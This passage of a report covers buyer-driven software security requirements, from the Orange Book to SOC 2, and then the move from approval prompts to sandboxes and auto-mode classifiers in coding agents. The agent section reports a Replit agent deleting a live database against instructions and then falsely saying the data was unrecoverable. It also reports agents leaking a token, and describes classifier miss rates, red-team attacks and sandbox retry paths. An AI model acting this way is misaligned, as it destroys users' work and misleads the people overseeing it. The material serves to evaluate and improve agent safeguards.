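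Neglected libraries may be the hardest to help. IFP most wanted to convert these, but it also wanted projects with enough tests to show that a translation works, and a library with one tired volunteer may not have them. A large user can sometimes do the work itself. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes how the company used AI to rewrite giflib, a C library for GIF images, in Rust. Its engineers used differential fuzzing, which feeds the same generated inputs to the old and new versions and compares the results. This can make up for some missing tests, because the old program supplies the expected answers. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the Rust version was as fast as the original, but AI translations still needed human oversight. Google can use such a library in its own products without waiting for anyone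 else, but smaller companies need somebody to maintain it for them.

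## Security requirements set by large buyers, 1983 to 2026

US agencies could only ask vendors to move to memory-safe languages, but they are also among the world's largest software customers and can refuse to buy. Since 1983 the US government, and later banks and other big companies, have tried to get safer products this way. Sometimes this changed a product for everyone. More often vendors responded with certificates, audit reports and signed statements, which can cost much less than improving the product and are hard for buyers to judge.

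### How one contract can change a product for everyone

Many security features are expensive to build but almost free to copy, so a single large customer can fund a feature for every user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vendor sells a program to one government department and a million other users, and that a new security feature would cost $2 million to build. The other users would pay nothing for it, but the department won't sign its next contract without it, and that contract is worth $5 million in profit before the cost of the feature. The vendor is $3 million better off building the feature than losing the contract.

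The vendor then has to decide whether to give its other users the feature too. A separate edition for the department would cost perhaps $400,000 a year to test and maintain. If the feature barely bothers the 1 million other users and loses the vendor 10 cents per user each year, the loss is $100,000, so a single version is cheaper. If it slows their work and loses the vendor $1 per user, the loss is $1 million, so the vendor will make a separate edition and only the department will benefit.

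The department's demand may not even get the feature built. If officials keep granting waivers, or the vendor knows that the department can't manage without its program, the vendor can earn the $5 million without spending the $2 million. If the contract accepts a $100,000 certificate whether or not the vendor builds the feature, the vendor will probably just get the certificate.

### The Orange Book and the Common Criteria

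The US Department of Defense published a standard for secure computer systems in 1983, known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. It ranked systems from D, the lowest level, to A1, the highest. Level C2 required a separate login for each person, control over who could open each file, and a record of security events.

Microsoft designed Windows NT to reach the Pentagon's C2 security rating and sold the same system to everyone. Ordinary businesses therefore got the file permissions and event logs that the Pentagon had asked for, although most applications sidestepped the permissions. The rating was a poor guide to normal use, since the first version of Windows NT to earn it, in 1995, did so on computers with no network connection.

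Anderson and Moore describe how the evaluations went wrong. Civil servants at the NSA carried them out at public expense, and worked so cautiously and slowly that products were often unusably out of date when they passed. Managers wanted the latest software, and agencies began to accept products whose vendors had only started an evaluation, which many never finished. Britain and Germany had their own incompatible schemes, so vendors found it harder to spread the cost of one evaluation over several governments.

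In the 1990s NATO governments replaced the Orange Book with the Common Criteria. Commercial laboratories now do most of the evaluations, and vendors pay them. This reduced the work for civil servants but gave the laboratories a reason to please vendors, who looked for the most lenient laboratory. The national agencies that license the laboratories were very reluctant to withdraw a licence, even after a scandal, because they feared this would undermine confidence in the whole scheme.

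Buyers could also misread an accurate certificate. A Common Criteria laboratory checks a specific list of security claims, and the level it awards mostly reflects how thoroughly it checked them. Windows 2000 passed at level 4 of 7 in 2002, against a list of requirements meant for well-managed offices without hostile users. In the summer of 2003, the Blaster worm spread through Windows 2000 and Windows XP computers around the world. The certificate may have been accurate, but it didn't cover the danger most customers faced.

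### FedRAMP and separate government clouds

Each US government agency that wanted to use a cloud service had to assess it separately. In 2011 the government set up FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, so that agencies could share an assessment. The vendor pays an accredited assessor to test its service against a standard list of controls, with more than 300 for a service of moderate risk. Once one agency has accepted the result, others can reuse it. A vendor can therefore reach a very large customer by paying for one expensive assessment, which ought to be a good way to improve the product for everyone.

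Several of the biggest vendors built separate government clouds instead. Amazon opened its GovCloud region in 2011, and Microsoft sells agencies a version of its office software that runs separately from the commercial one. Some of the government's demands, such as limits on which employees can reach the data, would have been expensive to meet for every customer. The editions share a lot of code, so other customers presumably get some of the improvements, but they don't benefit from rules about how a vendor runs the servers used by the government.

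FedRAMP was also difficult for small vendors, because they usually needed an agency to sponsor them and the process could take more than a year. In March 2025 the programme's managers announced a redesign, FedRAMP 20x, that would replace much of the paperwork with automated checks. This could make assessments cheaper and keep them up to date, although vendors will still have an incentive to do only what the checks measure.

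### Signed statements after SolarWinds

In December 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management program from SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the attackers then broke into a much smaller group of them, including several US agencies. Buyers had little chance of noticing the code, since the updates came from SolarWinds and carried its genuine digital signature. The weakness was in how SolarWinds built its software, which customers couldn't see.

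President Biden's executive order of May 2021 tried to use federal purchasing to make vendors develop software more securely. It told officials to define secure development practices and then require them of the government's suppliers. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, imposed the requirement in September 2022 in memorandum M-22-18. Before using certain software, agencies had to obtain an attestation, which is a supplier's signed statement that it follows specified security practices. CISA published a standard form in March 2024. Signers stated, among other things, that they built their software in protected environments and checked it for known flaws.

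Signing an attestation takes little effort, so it is normally weak evidence of security. A false statement to the US government was riskier than an empty claim in an advertisement because lying to the government can be a crime. But the risk was real only if somebody was likely to find out, and suppliers didn't need an outside test before signing. The form may have done more good inside companies, because a senior person had to sign it and would probably have asked the engineers whether it was true.

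According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), the Trump administration first dropped a plan to write the form into the government's general purchasing rules, which many companies took as a sign that it disliked the requirement. On 23 January 2026 it withdrew the requirement itself, when OMB's director, Vought, cancelled M-22-18 and a companion memorandum in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). He called the process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their needs, and ignored the dangers of insecure hardware.

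Companies had some reason to welcome the change. *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026), a law firm's alert, mentions the uncertainty that the attestation had created. But the two-page memorandum contains no figures on what the requirement cost or achieved. The standard form had existed for less than two years, so "unproven" was probably a fair description, but the claim that the requirement had diverted money from better uses was also unproven.

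Each agency must now decide what assurance it needs from suppliers, and should base its requirements on its own assessment of the risks. It must still keep a full inventory of its software and hardware. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains that the old form is no longer compulsory for every agency. An agency may still use it, and may also write contracts that require a supplier to provide a software bill of materials (a list of the components in a program) on request. For a cloud service, Vought told agencies to ask for a list covering the running system.

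Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) describes the rescission as a move away from a more standardised approach across the government, and warns that suppliers may see agencies' requirements change. An agency with good engineers could now ask for something more useful than a signed attestation, such as a particular protection in the product it uses most. But one agency has less bargaining power than all agencies together. A vendor that would have changed its product for the whole government may offer a small agency only a waiver request or extra paperwork.

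### What a SOC 2 report tells a buyer

Private companies also depend on suppliers whose work they can't see. Many of them send suppliers a security questionnaire, which may have hundreds of questions on topics such as passwords, backups and staff training. The supplier assesses its own security, and if it has 500 customers it may have to fill in 500 slightly different questionnaires. A single audit report that most customers accept saves much of this work, and an outside auditor has checked at least some of the answers.

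Software companies often use a SOC 2 report for this purpose. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for SOC reports, which date from 2011, and accountants do the examinations. In a Type 2 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the company's controls were suitably designed and worked over a period of time. A control is anything a company does to reduce a risk, such as checking new employees' backgrounds. According to the Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the controls can concern security, availability, the accuracy of processing, confidentiality or privacy.

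*Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), a report on the British hosting company ANS Group, illustrates how this works. ANS's managers described their system and listed their controls, and an auditor from A-LIGN tested those controls for the year to July 2025. The auditor questioned staff, watched them work, inspected documents and settings, and could repeat a procedure to see whether it gave the same result. To confirm that new employees had passed background checks, for instance, the auditor looked at the completed forms for a sample of those employees.

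One control required employees to acknowledge the staff handbook and code of conduct every year. The auditor sampled 25 current employees and found that none had done so. The auditor still concluded that ANS's controls had worked effectively "in all material respects". This was probably reasonable, since failing to acknowledge a handbook doesn't give an attacker access to a server. But a customer who had only heard that ANS "has SOC 2" wouldn't know about the exception, and would have to find it in more than 120 pages of test results.

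The auditor disclosed wide gaps in the examination. It covered only the controls that ANS's managers had specified. ANS runs part of its service on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the auditor assumed, without examining them, that Microsoft's controls and the precautions expected of ANS's customers were adequate.

For a software buyer, the biggest gap in a SOC 2 audit may be that it doesn't have to test the product itself. An auditor can confirm that a company reviews each change before release by checking records for a sample of changes, without having to attack the software. A browser maker could therefore receive a clean report from an auditor who had never tried to escape the browser's sandbox, as the Pwn2Own contestants spent weeks trying to do.

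SOC 2 reports are also hard to compare. They are meant for people who know enough about the system to interpret them, mainly current and prospective customers, business partners and regulators, so a magazine can't easily collect 20 of them and publish a ranking, as it could with antivirus programs.

### Faster and cheaper reports

Companies pay for their own SOC 2 reports, and many want one only because a customer's contract requires it, so they have good reason to choose a quick and cheap auditor. In February 2026 the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* described dozens of firms that sell software for gathering audit evidence. Some promised "compliance" within weeks or even hours. Most of these firms aren't accounting firms and can't sign a report, so some refer clients to a network of accountants, often at small firms.

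An auditor who connects the software to a client's systems can collect evidence automatically instead of asking for dozens of screenshots, and its makers argue that it makes SOC 2 affordable for more companies. But Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said of some reports that "they're all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". O'Brien and the other accountants quoted in the article compete with the cheaper firms, so they have an interest in saying this.

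The AICPA took the complaint seriously. Accounting firms must periodically let other accountants review their work, and in May 2026 the institute sent these reviewers an alert about SOC 2, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Examinations that use identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients don't meet professional standards. The AICPA warned that reviewers often can't detect this from one client's file, and that they may need to compare about five files if a firm's timetable looks unreasonable. It planned closer monitoring from June and has proposed changes to the criteria auditors use.

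A customer usually has only one report from each supplier. If the profession's own reviewers need about five reports to spot copied work, a customer has little chance of spotting it.

#### The allegations against Delve

A dispute over one of these software firms, Delve, became public in March 2026. Delve was an AI start-up founded by two students who had left MIT to build it, and it had reached a valuation of $300 million. In *Delve*, DeepDelver, an anonymous writer who claimed to be a former client, accused the firm of selling fake compliance and named several AI companies among its customers. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the main allegations are that Delve fabricated evidence for SOC 2 and for ISO 27001, an international security standard, and sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper testing.

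Delve denies this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that the company doesn't issue reports. Delve says its software collects information and produces a draft, then independent, licensed auditors test the controls and sign the final version. Customers can choose their own auditor. Delve describes the board minutes and policies it supplies as templates for customers to correct, and argues that reports resemble one another because clients adopt a standard set of controls.

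Delve's founders went further in an April video, calling the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and selected screenshots, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). By then the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory, which one of the founders described as "parting ways". The removal doesn't establish that the allegations are true.

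Delve's defence and the AICPA's alert are partly compatible. Two similar companies might well use the same standard controls, and their reports would then share a lot of wording. An auditor should still choose tests and sample sizes to suit each company, but a customer reading a single report can't tell whether the auditor did.

If a report turns out to be worthless, much of the harm falls on companies that had no part in producing it. IANS warns that these companies may be the ones facing legal claims and regulators. Some of Delve's clients process Americans' health records, and those patients would have had even less say in the choice of auditor.

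### Web sites with trust seals

Measuring whether SOC 2 reports identify safer suppliers is hard because nobody has an independent list of safe suppliers. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) addressed the same problem for an older kind of certificate. In the 2000s many web sites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an organisation that certified their privacy practices. Edelman compared sites with and without the seal, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested web sites automatically.

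SiteAdvisor gave a different email address to each form it found, then counted the messages that arrived at each address. It also downloaded programs from the sites, installed them on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman examined about half a million of the most popular sites and counted a site as untrustworthy if it failed such tests. He also looked at BBBOnLine, a rival seal with stricter requirements.

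| | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A site with TRUSTe's seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as one without it. Edelman argues that a seal should make a visitor more confident only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a well-informed visitor would have become slightly more suspicious on seeing it.

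Economists call this adverse selection. A seal helps a dubious site much more than one people already trust, so if both can get a seal easily, the dubious site is more likely to apply. TRUSTe collected fees from the sites it certified and relied mainly on their own statements. Edelman reports that TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years. The problem seems to have grown. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by his measure, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. This comparison is less certain because he had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour.

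TRUSTe's members still did worse when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or email forms. This comparison addresses the possible objection that certified sites were more complicated and so had more ways to fail an automatic test. His result for BBBOnLine is weaker, since three bad sites are too few to rule out luck. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also argued that SiteAdvisor sometimes judged honest sites too harshly. Edelman had named four certified sites as examples. TRUSTe replied that two had left the programme, and that a third had never had a seal and was on the membership list because of a database error. Edelman's figures relied on those lists, so such errors could affect them, but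 it would take quite a few to remove a difference this large.

The fourth site offered tracking software that sometimes installed itself without permission. TRUSTe replied that the requirements for its web site seal did not cover software, and that it was about to launch a separate programme for it. The seal may therefore have been accurate under those requirements, but visitors probably took it to mean that a site was safe, much as a customer may take a SOC 2 report to mean that a product is secure.

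BBBOnLine set stricter requirements for its privacy seal. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, a business association that handles complaints, and BBBOnLine evaluated them in detail. Applications piled up, and it had issued only 631 seals. It later closed the programme to new applicants, which suggests that a strict certificate may stay small if nobody is required to get it.

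Anderson and Moore wrote that some evaluation schemes were so poorly managed that a buyer would get a safer product by choosing at random than by choosing an approved one. Edelman's work on web sites supports this well for TRUSTe certification. The claim is only plausible for software evaluated under the Common Criteria, because their survey gives reasons to expect the same result, such as vendors choosing lenient laboratories, but doesn't compare approved and unapproved products. A buyer who makes such a certificate compulsory weakens the adverse selection, because good vendors then have to get it too, but vendors still have a strong incentive to look for an easy evaluator.

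### JPMorgan Chase's letter to its suppliers

A very large buyer can set its own security requirements instead of accepting a standard report. JPMorgan Chase, the biggest bank in the United States, sets minimum controls for its suppliers, and its *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (JPMorganChase, 2025) lists the changes it made in December 2025. In April 2025, its head of information security also published *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025), asking software vendors to put security ahead of rushing out features, and to build protections in or turn them on by default.

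Opet explained the problem much as Anderson had in 2001. According to SC Magazine UK's *JPMorgan CISO*, Opet wrote that fierce competition for market share led vendors to rush out products without complete security. Banking Dive reports that he also referred to incidents at JPMorgan's suppliers over the previous three years.

He also described why buyers find it hard to insist on changes. Vendors increasingly offer their software only as an online service, and QA Financial's *JPMorganChase CISO sounds alarm over SaaS-induced systemic risk* quotes him as saying this leaves companies "little choice but to rely heavily on a small set of leading service providers". A bank that runs on such a service can demand changes, but the provider knows that leaving would take the bank a long time. If the provider does agree to a change, it can reach many other customers quickly, because the provider usually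 runs a single version for most of them.

The letter publicly called on security specialists to work together, perhaps because Opet thought the bank's own contracts weren't enough. A vendor that refuses one customer might agree when 50 ask for the same thing, especially if the request is specific enough for engineers to build. It is hard to tell whether the letter led any vendor to change its product, since those that improved their defaults afterwards had other reasons.

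### Microsoft's charge for detailed logs

Vendors can also sell security as an extra, which earns money from customers who value it but leaves the others without it. Microsoft did this with some of the logs, or records of who did what and when, for its online email service. Customers on cheaper plans got basic logs, and only those on a more expensive plan could see when somebody had opened individual messages. Customers with their own security teams were willing to pay for this record, but few others would have known they lacked it.

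In June 2023, security staff at the US State Department, which had paid for detailed logs, noticed unusual access to its mailboxes. Hackers linked to China had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The department warned Microsoft, which found that the intrusion had reached about 22 organisations and more than 500 people. Victims on cheaper plans could hardly have detected the intrusion, because their logs didn't include the evidence.

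Microsoft was asking customers to pay extra for logs that could reveal its own flaw. One department bought the logs to protect itself and ended up alerting all the other victims, who had no way to share the cost. As with Lojack, each buyer had too little reason to pay because part of the benefit went to others.

Microsoft changed its policy in July 2023, within days of the breach becoming public and after discussions with CISA. It promised to give all customers more detailed logs at no extra charge and to keep standard logs for 180 days instead of 90. Federal agencies received the new logs by February 2024.

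Here a large buyer changed a product for everyone, but not through a contract. The government depended heavily on Microsoft and made no credible threat to leave. Publicity probably mattered more. Everyone could understand that some victims had been unable to see the attack because they hadn't bought a better plan, and storing extra logs cost Microsoft little compared with the damage to its reputation. Few missing protections are so easy to explain, and even this one was fixed only after customers had been hacked.

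### The Secure by Design pledge

CISA tried to get similar changes without waiting for a breach. In May 2024 it launched its Secure by Design pledge with 68 software companies, and others joined later. Signatories promised to work towards seven goals and show measurable progress within a year. The goals included getting more customers to use multi-factor authentication and install security updates, reducing default passwords, and giving customers better evidence of intrusions, for instance by providing logs at no extra charge.

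These requests were better than a general promise to take security seriously because outsiders can check many of them, such as whether a product still comes with a default password. But the pledge wasn't legally binding, and each company could choose how to measure its progress. One might report the share of customers using a second login step, while another might report how many reminders it had sent. Signers published accounts of what they had done, but CISA had no common measure for ranking the companies.

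Some of the clearest improvements by signers had been announced before the pledge. Amazon's cloud business began requiring a second login step for customers' most powerful accounts in 2024, but it had announced the plan in October 2023. Microsoft had promised the free logs ten months before the pledge. Other companies may have moved faster because they had signed. A signer that did nothing risked some embarrassment but no federal sales, since agencies could still buy from it and from companies that had never signed.

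## Coding agents move from approval prompts to sandboxes, 2025 to 2026

In early 2025, coding agents' usual protection was an approval prompt before each risky step. By October 2026, four widely used tools (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and the code editor Cursor) had a built-in sandbox. Vendors added these without a purchasing rule or a government pledge. Developers were tired of answering prompts, and a sandbox let vendors remove most of them. But the sandbox was still off by default in Claude Code and Copilot, and developers had easier ways to avoid the prompts than using a sandbox.

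### How the tools changed

When Anthropic launched Claude Code in early 2025, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before editing files, running commands or using the network. Within weeks, Anthropic noticed "approval fatigue". Users who saw many prompts paid less attention to each one.

Vendors let users turn approval prompts off. Claude Code has an option that skips its permission checks, Codex has a full-access mode, and Cursor has a mode called Run Everything. A developer can use these to start a long task and walk away, but has little protection if the agent makes a mistake.

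In a widely known incident in July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building with it. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything. The agent then wrongly reported that he couldn't get the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company, which hosts its customers' projects in its own cloud, began separating their test databases from their live ones.

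Replit's remedy, like a sandbox, limited what the agent could reach. A sandbox on Lemkin's laptop wouldn't have helped, because the agent ran on Replit's servers and had permission to use the database.

Anthropic reported similar incidents of its own, in which one agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster and another tried to change a live database. It is hard to say how much any single incident influenced the vendors, who mostly promoted their sandboxes as a way to reduce interruptions.

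By August 2025 Codex ran in a sandbox by default, with much the same limits as in 2026, according to OpenAI. Windows users had no such sandbox. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that when he joined the Codex team in September 2025, these users had to choose between approving nearly every command, which he calls "inefficient and pesky", and giving the agent full access.

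In October 2025 Anthropic added an optional sandbox to Claude Code. Later that month, Cursor began sandboxing its agent's commands by default on Macs, as its *2.0 · Changelog* records. Cursor's users could already list commands that the agent could run without asking, but many had made their lists too broad. According to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, the company chose to sandbox those commands rather than build a more detailed list system. It introduced the sandbox to individual subscribers first and left companies until later.

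In 2026 vendors began using models to answer the remaining approval prompts. Anthropic introduced auto mode early in the year. In May, Cursor stopped offering its Ask Every Time mode to new users, and a week later it made Auto-review the recommended default, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*. Auto-review runs commands in the sandbox where possible and sends most others to a classifier. Codex has an optional reviewer that considers only requests to go beyond the sandbox, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

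On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. GitHub released Copilot's local sandbox as a preview in June and made it generally available on 7 October. Every Copilot subscription included it at no extra cost (GitHub, 2026).

### Why approval failed

Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, and a later figure was 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users weren't reading them. But Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before it started work, so they were willing to refuse when they had something worth reading.

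Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real customer database. Real developers may well be more careful. But even if they caught dangerous commands three times as often, they would still approve more than half of them.

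Experienced users let Claude Code act without asking for approval about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted it more often while it worked. This seems a sensible way to supervise a capable assistant, because a developer can learn more from watching where the work is going than from reading each command. It fails when the harm is immediate, as with a deletion, or when nobody is watching. Anthropic also expects this kind of supervision to become less reliable as agents write more complicated commands and developers run several agents at once.

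Many users had turned off some or all approval prompts. In June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks. Without a sandbox, these users would often have had no protection.

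Anthropic reports that its sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. A developer who used to see 100 prompts a day would then see 16, and answering them would take less than three minutes instead of about 17, assuming ten seconds each. The larger benefit is that the agent can work longer without stopping. Over an eight-hour day, the prompts would come about every 30 minutes instead of every five. The reduction depends on the work, and a developer whose tasks often need new web addresses will see more prompts.

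Fewer prompts might also make people more attentive, but the experiment suggests this would help only a little, since the testers missed most dangerous commands even early on. Most of the sandbox's protection comes from limiting what the other 84 commands, which run without approval, can change outside the project.

### Auto mode's results

In the same experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that it allowed. This is strong evidence that the classifier blocks obvious danger more reliably than people clicking through prompts.

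Auto mode has more difficulty when it is unclear what the user authorised. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test with 128 such scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. Many of these were edits to project files, which the agent can make without consulting the classifier. The test probably used an earlier version than the one that produced the 89% result, but the different tasks may explain more of the gap. It is easier for a classifier to recognise a command that deletes a database than to decide whether "clean this up" authorised it.

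Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo withheld some of the attacks from Anthropic, so the improvement didn't come only from fixing examples Anthropic had seen.

Anthropic then looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own modes, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves. The severity ratings also came from another model.

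In an early test on Anthropic employees' work, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, and the agent could usually find another way to proceed. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Auto mode therefore gives developers much the same visible benefit as a sandbox. In August, Anthropic stopped charging individual and team subscribers for the extra computing the classifier uses.

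### How the built-in sandboxes work

On a Mac, all four tools use Seatbelt, a system built into macOS, to limit a command and any program it starts. The tool supplies a list of rules, and macOS applies them whenever the command tries to open a file or make a connection. Cursor points out that Chrome's sandbox also uses Seatbelt.

Linux offers several ways to restrict a command. A program called bubblewrap can hide folders from the command or make them read-only, and can block its access to outside networks. Another method combines Landlock, which restricts the files a program can open, with seccomp, which blocks selected requests to the operating system. Codex used Landlock and seccomp in August 2025, according to OpenAI's *Platform sandboxing details* (2025), but has since switched to bubblewrap with seccomp. Cursor uses Landlock where it can and bubblewrap otherwise.

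Sandboxing was more difficult on Windows. InfoQ's *How OpenAI Built a Secure Windows Sandbox for Codex Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI designed its own sandbox because no single Windows feature suited a coding agent.

Development tools often need some network access, for example to download a software package. Claude Code sends a sandboxed command's traffic through a proxy, a small program outside the sandbox that checks each address against a list. If an address is new, the user or the classifier decides whether to allow it.

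All four tools have a way to rerun a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user normally has to approve the rerun, while in auto mode the classifier determines whether it is allowed. If the user has chosen to skip permission checks, the command reruns without approval. Developers can turn off these retries, but by default the agent can often get past the sandbox's limits if a tired user approves the rerun or the classifier allows it by mistake.

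#### What a virtual machine adds

The built-in sandboxes share the computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, with every other program, so a flaw in the kernel might let a command escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and can access only the folders that the user shares with it. An attacker who took over the virtual machine would still need another flaw to reach the rest of the computer.

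This extra protection has drawbacks. A virtual machine takes longer to start and needs its own memory. When Anthropic ran all of Claude Cowork inside one, any failure at startup made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program out of the virtual machine so that the agent could still respond, and kept only code execution inside. According to Anthropic, some companies also asked why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

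Developers can also rent an isolated environment instead of running one themselves. During the June 2026 preview, GitHub's local sandbox was free, while its cloud sandbox cost $0.000024 per second for computing plus $0.000003 per second for each gigabyte of memory. A session with 8 gigabytes would have cost about 17 cents an hour, before storage.

No form of isolation has been perfect. Anthropic reports that the standard components in its products have held up, but that some of the code it wrote around them has failed.

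### Different defaults

Cornelißen (2026), in *Agenten-Sandbox*, compared the four tools the day after Copilot's sandbox became generally available and found that two left the sandbox off by default. The table uses the latest vendor documentation, which dates from June 2026 for Codex, October for Claude Code, and November for Cursor and Copilot. Where a sandbox is off by default, the network and file columns describe how it behaves when turned on.

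| Tool | Sandbox on by default? | Network access | File reading | Operating systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Yes | Off | No general limit stated | macOS, Linux, Windows |
| Cursor | Yes, in the recommended mode | A list of common development sites | Almost the whole computer | macOS, Linux, Windows through WSL2 |
| Claude Code | No | No sites allowed until the user or classifier approves them | Almost the whole computer | macOS, Linux, Windows through WSL2 |
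| Copilot | No, unless an employer requires it | Internet on | The project and selected system and tool folders | macOS, Linux, recent Windows 11 |

WSL2 is a Linux system that runs inside Windows. Developers who use Claude Code or Cursor directly on Windows have no built-in sandbox.

Sandboxes differ in what they restrict, even when they are turned on. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read widely but restricts where they can send data. Copilot's does roughly the opposite, although GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* explains that the sandbox gives commands placeholders instead of the developer's real GitHub credentials. A local proxy inserts the real credentials only in requests to approved destinations.

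Codex has the most cautious network setting of the four. Cursor's is more convenient because an agent can download most common packages without asking, but the sites it allows by default include large ones where anyone can publish. In October 2026 Cursor added a setting that makes the agent ask before reading files outside the project. It is off unless the user or their employer turns it on.

The sandboxes also differ in how much of the agent they cover. By default, Copilot's sandbox covers local connectors to other software, which Claude Code and Cursor leave outside theirs, according to Cornelißen. GitHub (2026) says that if the operating system can't enforce the requested limits, the Copilot app reports an error instead of running the command without a sandbox. A company that turns on Copilot's sandbox may therefore get broader coverage than from a rival whose sandbox is already on.

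### Why leave a sandbox off?

A sandbox can break tools that used to work. The day after upgrading to Cursor 2.0, a user complained that the agent could no longer run SSH or SCP, programs for controlling other computers and copying files to them. In *Cursor 2.0 Sandbox Deliberately Breaking SSH/SCP in Agent*, the user called the change "a huge step backward" and asked for a way to turn it off. One complaint doesn't show how many people had the problem, but many developers use these programs every day.

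Cursor kept its sandbox on but made it less strict. In 2025, sandboxed commands had no network access by default. By November 2026, they could reach the sites on Cursor's list, and a command that needed more access could be sent to the classifier. Google made similar compromises to keep existing websites working in Chrome.

Claude Code's sandbox has some of the same problems. According to Anthropic, plain SSH and most programs that connect to databases can't get through the sandbox's proxy, even if the user has allowed the address. Other tools, such as some Docker commands, may have to run outside the sandbox. Anthropic's engineers called sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure it for each new thing the agent needs to do.

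Vendors also have to help users whose computers can't run the sandbox. On Linux, Claude Code needs two extra packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu may block one of them until the user changes a security setting. Copilot's sandbox requires a recent version of Windows 11 with certain updates. GitHub advises people who have trouble with Git or PowerShell to install the September 2026 update. That update came out only weeks before the general release, so many office computers probably didn't have it yet. Since Copilot won't run a sandboxed command that it can't protect, turning the sandbox on for everyone could have stopped the agent from working on those machines.

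Vendors also have reason to avoid such problems because they compete on ease of use. A developer can try two agents in one afternoon and may prefer the one that installs a package without an error. But this competition doesn't force every vendor to leave the sandbox off. Codex and Cursor turned theirs on, and so did Zed, a smaller code editor whose agent can't write outside the project or use the network without permission.

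Codex had an advantage because it adopted its sandbox default early, before most of its users got used to unrestricted commands. Chrome had a similar advantage over Firefox with add-ons. Timing can't be the whole explanation, though, because Cursor turned on its sandbox for people already using its agent.

For Claude Code, auto mode is probably a large part of the answer. It removes most prompts without blocking SSH or requiring extra packages, and it works on Windows computers that can't run the sandbox. Customers who mainly want fewer interruptions have little reason to ask for the sandbox as well. It would still protect them when auto mode's classifier made a mistake, but they would rarely notice the benefit.

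Copilot's sandbox may be off by default partly because it is new. It reached general release only four months after its first preview, and GitHub could turn it on later, as Google did with site isolation after testing it on small groups. Neither Anthropic nor GitHub seems to have explained its choice in detail, so these reasons are partly guesswork.

### Did autonomy sell the sandbox?

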